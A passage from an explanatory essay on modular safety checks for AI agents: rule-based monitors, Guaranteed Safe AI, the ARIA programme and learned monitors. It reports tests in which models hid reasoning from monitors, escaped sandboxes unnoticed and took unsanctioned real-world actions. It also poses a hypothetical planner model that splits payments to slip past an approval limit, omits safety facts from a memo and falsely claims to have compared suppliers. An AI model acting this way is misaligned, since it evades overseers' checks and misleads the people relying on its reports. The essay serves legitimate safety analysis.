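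The argument for exactly three layers rests on timing. The caregiver's intent is known before the robot moves, the state of the corridor only once the sensors report it, and the robot's path only while it is moving. Because a check can't use information that isn't available yet, Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either leave something uncertified or contain the three stages internally.

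The last clause makes the claim very hard to refute, because even a single program that checks the plan, then the surroundings and then the movement counts as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. The argument therefore shows much more about when checks must happen than about how many components a system needs.

The refund agent is also a poor fit. It doesn't move, so it has no use for a layer that handles physical motion, and the proof explicitly assumes that physical failures are possible. The first layer is supposed to certify that a plan complies with policy before the agent observes anything, but nobody can tell whether a refund meets the 30-day limit without looking up the delivery date. Applying the airline's rule against cancelling a flight that has already departed also requires a lookup. An agent that makes ten lookups receives new information ten times, so it may need a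 check before every action, and there is no particular reason to have three layers.

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that engineers couldn't estimate the probabilities in the exact formula separately with fewer stages. But the formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any three events. An auditor with complete logs could estimate each probability afterwards, even if a checker lacked some information when it decided.

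A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that approving a plan at the start isn't enough, because some of the facts that matter arrive later. Bensalem and colleagues also acknowledge that the steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so standard statistics don't apply, and that layers that share a language model may fail together. When engineers replace that model, they have to estimate the probabilities again. Wan and colleagues' bound for a single monitor avoids this.

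### Sorting the policies

The shop's policies fall into three groups.

| Policy | What can enforce it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than the price | A rule | Both numbers are in the records |
| A manager approves refunds above €100 | A rule | The approval is a recorded event |
| Pay only the account that paid for the order | A rule | The system can trace the account's source |
| Refund only items that were faulty on arrival | A learned judgement | Someone must interpret a photo or a story |
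| Offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks | A learned judgement | People ask in countless ways |
| Don't state anything the records don't support | A learned judgement | Free text has to be compared with evidence |
| Do nothing unsafe | Nothing reliable at present | Nobody has defined "unsafe" |
| Make sensible exceptions for deserving customers | Nothing reliable at present | The shop's own staff would disagree |

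The policies in the last two rows depend on whether something is "unsafe" or someone is "deserving". A model will produce an answer, but there is no agreed standard to score it against. In the rows above, people broadly agree on what it means for a kettle to be faulty on arrival, so engineers can measure how often a model gets it right. Hong and colleagues ran into the lack of a standard when they tried to reconstruct the unwritten rules of other benchmarks. One benchmark expected an agent to refuse a question about a sales lead because of privacy, but to answer an almost identical question in another task, so no rule could satisfy both.

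Engineers can sometimes move a policy into the first group by rewriting it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A rule can enforce that, but a customer who writes "I want something for the delay" would get no compensation. The shop could also refund any item under €30 without asking about faults, and accept that some people will take advantage.

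Rules can also limit the damage from a wrong judgement, even when the judgement itself can't be reduced to rules. Suppose a language model decides from photos whether items were faulty, and a rule caps its refunds at €100 per order and €2,000 a day. A person decides any refund above those limits. Even if every photo is fake and the model accepts them all, the shop loses at most €2,000 a day. If the shop runs several agents, they must share one daily cap, because with separate caps the possible loss grows with each agent.

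## Can the approach extend to general-purpose AI?

The shop can write rules for its refund agent because refunds leave records and the agent has one job. A general-purpose assistant may write software and give medical advice, and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might cause harm. The most ambitious proposal for bringing such systems under formal checks is Guaranteed Safe AI, the family of approaches that Bloomfield and Rushby consider speculative. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal.

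Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can find faults but can't show that none remain, particularly if a system can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

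### A model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed Safe AI adds three parts to an AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI, or only its latest output, and produces a certificate that other people can check. The certificate may prove that a violation is impossible within the world model or put an upper limit on the probability of one.

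Suppose an AI schedules a grid battery that holds 60 megawatt-hours, and the specification requires it to keep at least 20 for a hospital. The AI proposes to sell 10 megawatt-hours each hour for three hours. According to the world model, the town may draw up to 3 more each hour. In the worst case, the battery ends with 60 − 3 × (10 + 3) = 21 megawatt-hours, so the verifier approves the plan. This calculation is the certificate. A fourth hour of sales could leave only 8 megawatt-hours, so the verifier would reject the longer plan.

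The certificate is valid however the AI arrived at the plan, but its proof covers only the model. If a heatwave raises the town's demand to 5 megawatt-hours an hour, the approved plan leaves the battery with 15 megawatt-hours, a quarter less than the hospital's reserve, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues want certificates to allow for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that is safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n* over *n* steps. If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 1,000, the three-hour plan is safe with a probability of at least 99.7%. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the guaranteed probability falls to about 0.02%, which is too low to be useful. To guarantee 99% for a year, the model could be wrong in at most about one hour in 870,000, and there would have to be evidence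 that its error rate was that low.

### How far the comparison with aircraft goes

An aircraft with runtime assurance already has all three parts.

| Part | In the Guardrails tests on the F-16 | For a general-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations for how the jet moves | How people, institutions and living things respond to what it does |
| Specification | Altitude and load limits, a boundary on a map | "Cause no serious harm" |
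| Verifier | A program that simulates the recovery turn and checks it against the limits | A proof that covers every relevant consequence |

The jet's model needed only a few variables, which conventional instruments could supply, and it was still slightly wrong about the load. If an assistant advises a patient to stop taking a medicine, the result depends on the diagnosis, the patient's other medicines, whether the patient follows the advice and whether a doctor notices a problem in time, and the assistant has no instrument to measure most of these.

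The fallback also means that a flight monitor needs to predict only as far as the end of the recovery manoeuvre, because from there the aircraft can stay safe for a long time. The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI is much more demanding, since it requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. No fallback can undo advice an assistant has given or a document it has published, so the verifier has to predict what people will do with them for as long as it could matter.

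Some uses lie between these extremes. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with two specifications, a full one for the kinds of scene its designers have modelled and a smaller one for everything else. Runtime monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over when they don't. This design resembles the Simplex architecture, and it depends on the car having a reasonable action available in scenes that nobody modelled.

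### Harm is hard to specify

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification. They acknowledge that even a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice raises serious problems. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

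Replacing a goal with a measurable substitute can make things worse. Suppose a hospital's AI must keep the number of patients who return within a month below some limit. That number normally falls when care improves, but it also falls if the AI makes appointments harder to get. The better the AI is at planning, the more likely it is to find a way to meet the limit without improving care. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target.

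One reply is to put learned components inside the specification. The top level would be a logical formula, and neural networks would classify whether terms like "injured" or "consented" apply in a given case. This allows broader specifications, but a network can learn the wrong meaning for a term, as in the example of swapped symbols for pedestrians and red lights.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so theirs isn't the only one with this difficulty. They are right, but the approaches differ in how exact the statement has to be. A rough training signal can still produce a useful assistant, which people then correct as they notice problems, but a guarantee against a worst-case proposer fails once the proposer finds any gap in the statement.

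A more practical reply is to specify less. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that provably block logins without the right credentials. For the synthesiser, the specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and a program can check every order against it. But the list would cover only known dangers. To prove that the synthesiser will never make anything dangerous, engineers would need a model of what each new sequence does in a living body.

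### Models of people and biology

The lack of such models is the main point of Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with them, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is rarely available outside a laboratory. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection more bluntly in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the biology in one proposal amounts to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics alone.

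Their main answer is to include the uncertainty in the model. For human behaviour, the model can include everything a person might do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe in every case. The RSS rule for following distance does this by assuming that the car in front may brake at any rate up to a limit. This works because tyres and brakes set that limit. No comparable limit applies to how a reader responds to an email. If the model lets the reader do anything, the verifier can never approve an email, since the reader might respond by hurting someone. If engineers include only the plausible responses, they need a theory of which responses are plausible, and a persuasive AI may be good at getting readers to respond in ways the theory excludes.

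Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the worry is self-defeating, because an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This argument seems hasty. The AI's knowledge may exist only in its weights, where nobody can audit it. An AI also needs to predict the outcome of only one plan to do damage, whereas a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the AI might propose.

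Lastly, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because the grid engineer can look up the figure of 3 megawatt-hours, ask where it came from and raise it before a heatwave. Testing also relies on assumptions, such as that conditions in use will resemble those in the tests, but these are harder to find and correct. The advantage shrinks as the model grows, because people can't question millions of assumptions individually.

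### The part that AI has made easier

In 2024, the verifier also looked like a serious obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and they hoped AI would take over most of it. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 show that this has largely happened. The objection that proofs would remain too laborious is now much weaker, but the objections about harm, people and biology are about as strong as before.

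AI can also help find certificates for systems that contain neural networks. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the British research programme of the same name, describes training a network to produce such a certificate, a compact mathematical object (such as a barrier function) whose existence implies that the system is safe. Finding a certificate is hard, but checking it takes far less work, so overseers don't need to trust the network that found it.

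No program can check whether a specification matches what people want, but an AI can help people choose between drafts. Suppose one draft for the battery requires the reserve never to fall below 20 megawatt-hours, and another requires it to average at least 20 over a day. An AI could generate a day that satisfies the second draft even though the battery is empty for two hours, and hospital staff would immediately know that they wanted the first. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must then audit carefully.

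Another idea is to replace the network with a program that can be verified. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an automated tool that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote the network's learned algorithm as a Python program. Tegmark's team then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Nobody has extracted a comparable program from a large language model, and it isn't clear that one short enough to verify exists.

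Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to build verified software but doesn't think it can substitute for work on AI safety. A company that offered only verified tools would lose customers to companies with general-purpose AI, and the general-purpose AI would still need overseeing.

### What the funded programmes have produced

Ammann directs the largest test of these ideas, *Safeguarded AI*, which has £59 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI act in critical settings only with a mathematical guarantee. Researchers would demonstrate the gatekeeper on problems such as balancing an electricity grid, and the results were meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

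ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In late 2025, it cancelled an £18 million award for a team that would have developed the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that commercial models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications. It had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but now says that events have disproved this. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

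ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now mostly funds cybersecurity and tools that AI agents can use to produce verified models, software and hardware. Eight new projects share £22 million. Under the current call on the programme's funding page, teams build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system.

This is a sensible use of the money, but the original programme would have checked what a powerful AI does, while the new one mainly uses powerful AI to check other things. The change isn't evidence that a gatekeeper can't work, because ARIA did not build one and see it fail. But it means the best-funded attempt probably won't settle the question. In one of the earlier application projects, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. This is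 useful groundwork, but still far from any guarantee about an AI that runs a supply chain.

The best evidence for the new direction comes from an older project that Ammann cites, HACMS, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, including a small operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. These components were conventional software with clear specifications. They could confine a learned component, much as the hypervisor on the rover did, but verifying them doesn't establish what the learned component should be allowed to do.

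DARPA's newer programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, is closer to the subject of modular design. At its launch, DARPA (2022) argued that machine learning lacks transparency and robustness, while symbolic systems can be assured but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the teams that would try to combine the two. One was at SRI, whose project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, lists $5.4 million in funding.

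These announcements set out aims and contain no measured results. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, which describes another project in the programme, anticipates shorter training, more robustness to noise and attacks, and more confidence in the system's performance "if successful". The university expects the claimed advantages of neurosymbolic AI to hold for engineered systems, but says they "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

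Success might not prove the value of a modular split either. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for algorithms that "deeply integrate" symbolic reasoning with machine learning. A system built this way could outperform a network alone and still lack a separate monitor that engineers can verify by itself.

### More tractable than what?

Nobody can yet guarantee that a general-purpose AI is safe, so it is fairer to compare the modular approach with the methods developers use now. One is a learned monitor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that developers typically have one advanced model review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Another is interpretability, which examines the activity inside a network.

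| Method | Harms it can cover | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for actions | Those that people can define from recorded facts | False facts, missing rules, a way around the monitor |
| A second model as monitor | Vaguer ones too, such as a misleading report | Unwritten reasoning, harmful actions that look ordinary |
| Reading internal activity | Potentially those that leave no trace in the text | Errors in interpreting the activity |

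Learned monitors have by far the widest scope of the methods in regular use. They can flag a cruel email or a suspicious pattern of file deletions even if no one has defined "cruel" or "suspicious". But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and AISI's tests suggest that the conditions these techniques depend on are getting worse.

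*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these conditions are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives several of the results. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less a monitor can learn from its text. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

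*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a 2026 paper by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, found that models that are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale up.

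A rule that caps refunds at the purchase price doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so none of this weakens it. This considerable advantage grows as models improve. However, monitoring actions alone is not enough. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all its runs, so if refusals were equally common in that sandbox, about 16% of runs there ended in an undetected escape. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

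The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. This suggests that strict sandbox rules and a learned monitor can complement each other. The rules may not stop every escape, but they can force a model to take more conspicuous steps, which the monitor is more likely to notice.

Interpretability could in principle reveal a plan that a model never writes down, but its leading researchers have lowered their ambitions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and others on Google DeepMind's team, described a similar change a year earlier. Translating a model's internal activity into text has worked better. Anthropic already uses tools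 that do this in monitors for its deployed models, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Rules are therefore more tractable than either alternative for harms that people can define. For other harms, there is no rule to verify, so the comparison hardly applies. In May 2026, Taylor gave a personal view of the institute's earlier warnings about oversight, calling the present situation "pretty decent" but "not great, not terrible". Most of that oversight consists of people and learned monitors reading text, and this reading is getting harder.

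### A large model inside one module

A company could draw a modular diagram of its system in which the box labelled "planner" contains a general-purpose language model. The diagram doesn't limit what the model can do, so it could still persuade and deceive as well as plan.

Suppose the company uses it to choose suppliers. The rules allow payments only to registered suppliers and require a manager to approve any payment above €10,000. Suppose also that training has biased the model towards a supplier that charges too much and has a poor safety record.

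The model can get around the limit by splitting a €72,000 order into eight payments of €9,000, each of which passes the check. Engineers can fix this by capping the total paid to each supplier, but only if they think of doing so.

Persuasion is harder to prevent. Suppose that, with the cap in place, the model writes the manager a well-argued memo that mentions the supplier's fast delivery but omits its safety record. The rule leaves the final decision to the manager, who relies on the model's information and approves the order. The monitor confirms that the supplier is registered and the approval is genuine, then allows the payment. It can't interpret the memo, so it doesn't detect the omission.

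The model could also say in the memo that it compared five suppliers when it looked up only two. A program could catch this by counting the lookups in the log, but it couldn't tell whether a model that looked up all five had compared them fairly.

Guaranteed Safe AI has an answer to some of this. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testing can't easily rule out a system that behaves well only during tests, whereas a certificate doesn't depend on the AI's good behaviour. This works for the battery, because a correct verifier with an accurate model would reject an unsafe plan even from an AI trying to cause a blackout. For the memo, the verifier would need a model of how the manager forms a judgement, which is one of the missing models of people discussed earlier.

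Dividing the work among more models helps less than one might expect. The company could use one model to gather facts, another to write the memo and a third to criticise it. If all three are copies of the same model, they may share the bias. If they come from different developers, the critic is more likely to flag it, but the critic is still a learned monitor, with the weaknesses of other learned monitors.

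Rules enforced at the boundary of an AI system's environment can still limit the damage it does. In July 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off and live internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. An effective block on outside connections would have protected them whatever the model was planning, and the institute no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests. But many useful agents can't do their work without internet access.

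The purchasing company faces the same choice with its memos. It could replace them with a fixed form that a program fills in from company records, showing each supplier's price, delivery time and safety record. The model would have little chance to mislead the manager, but it also could not report that the cheapest supplier is about to close its factory unless the form had a field for that.
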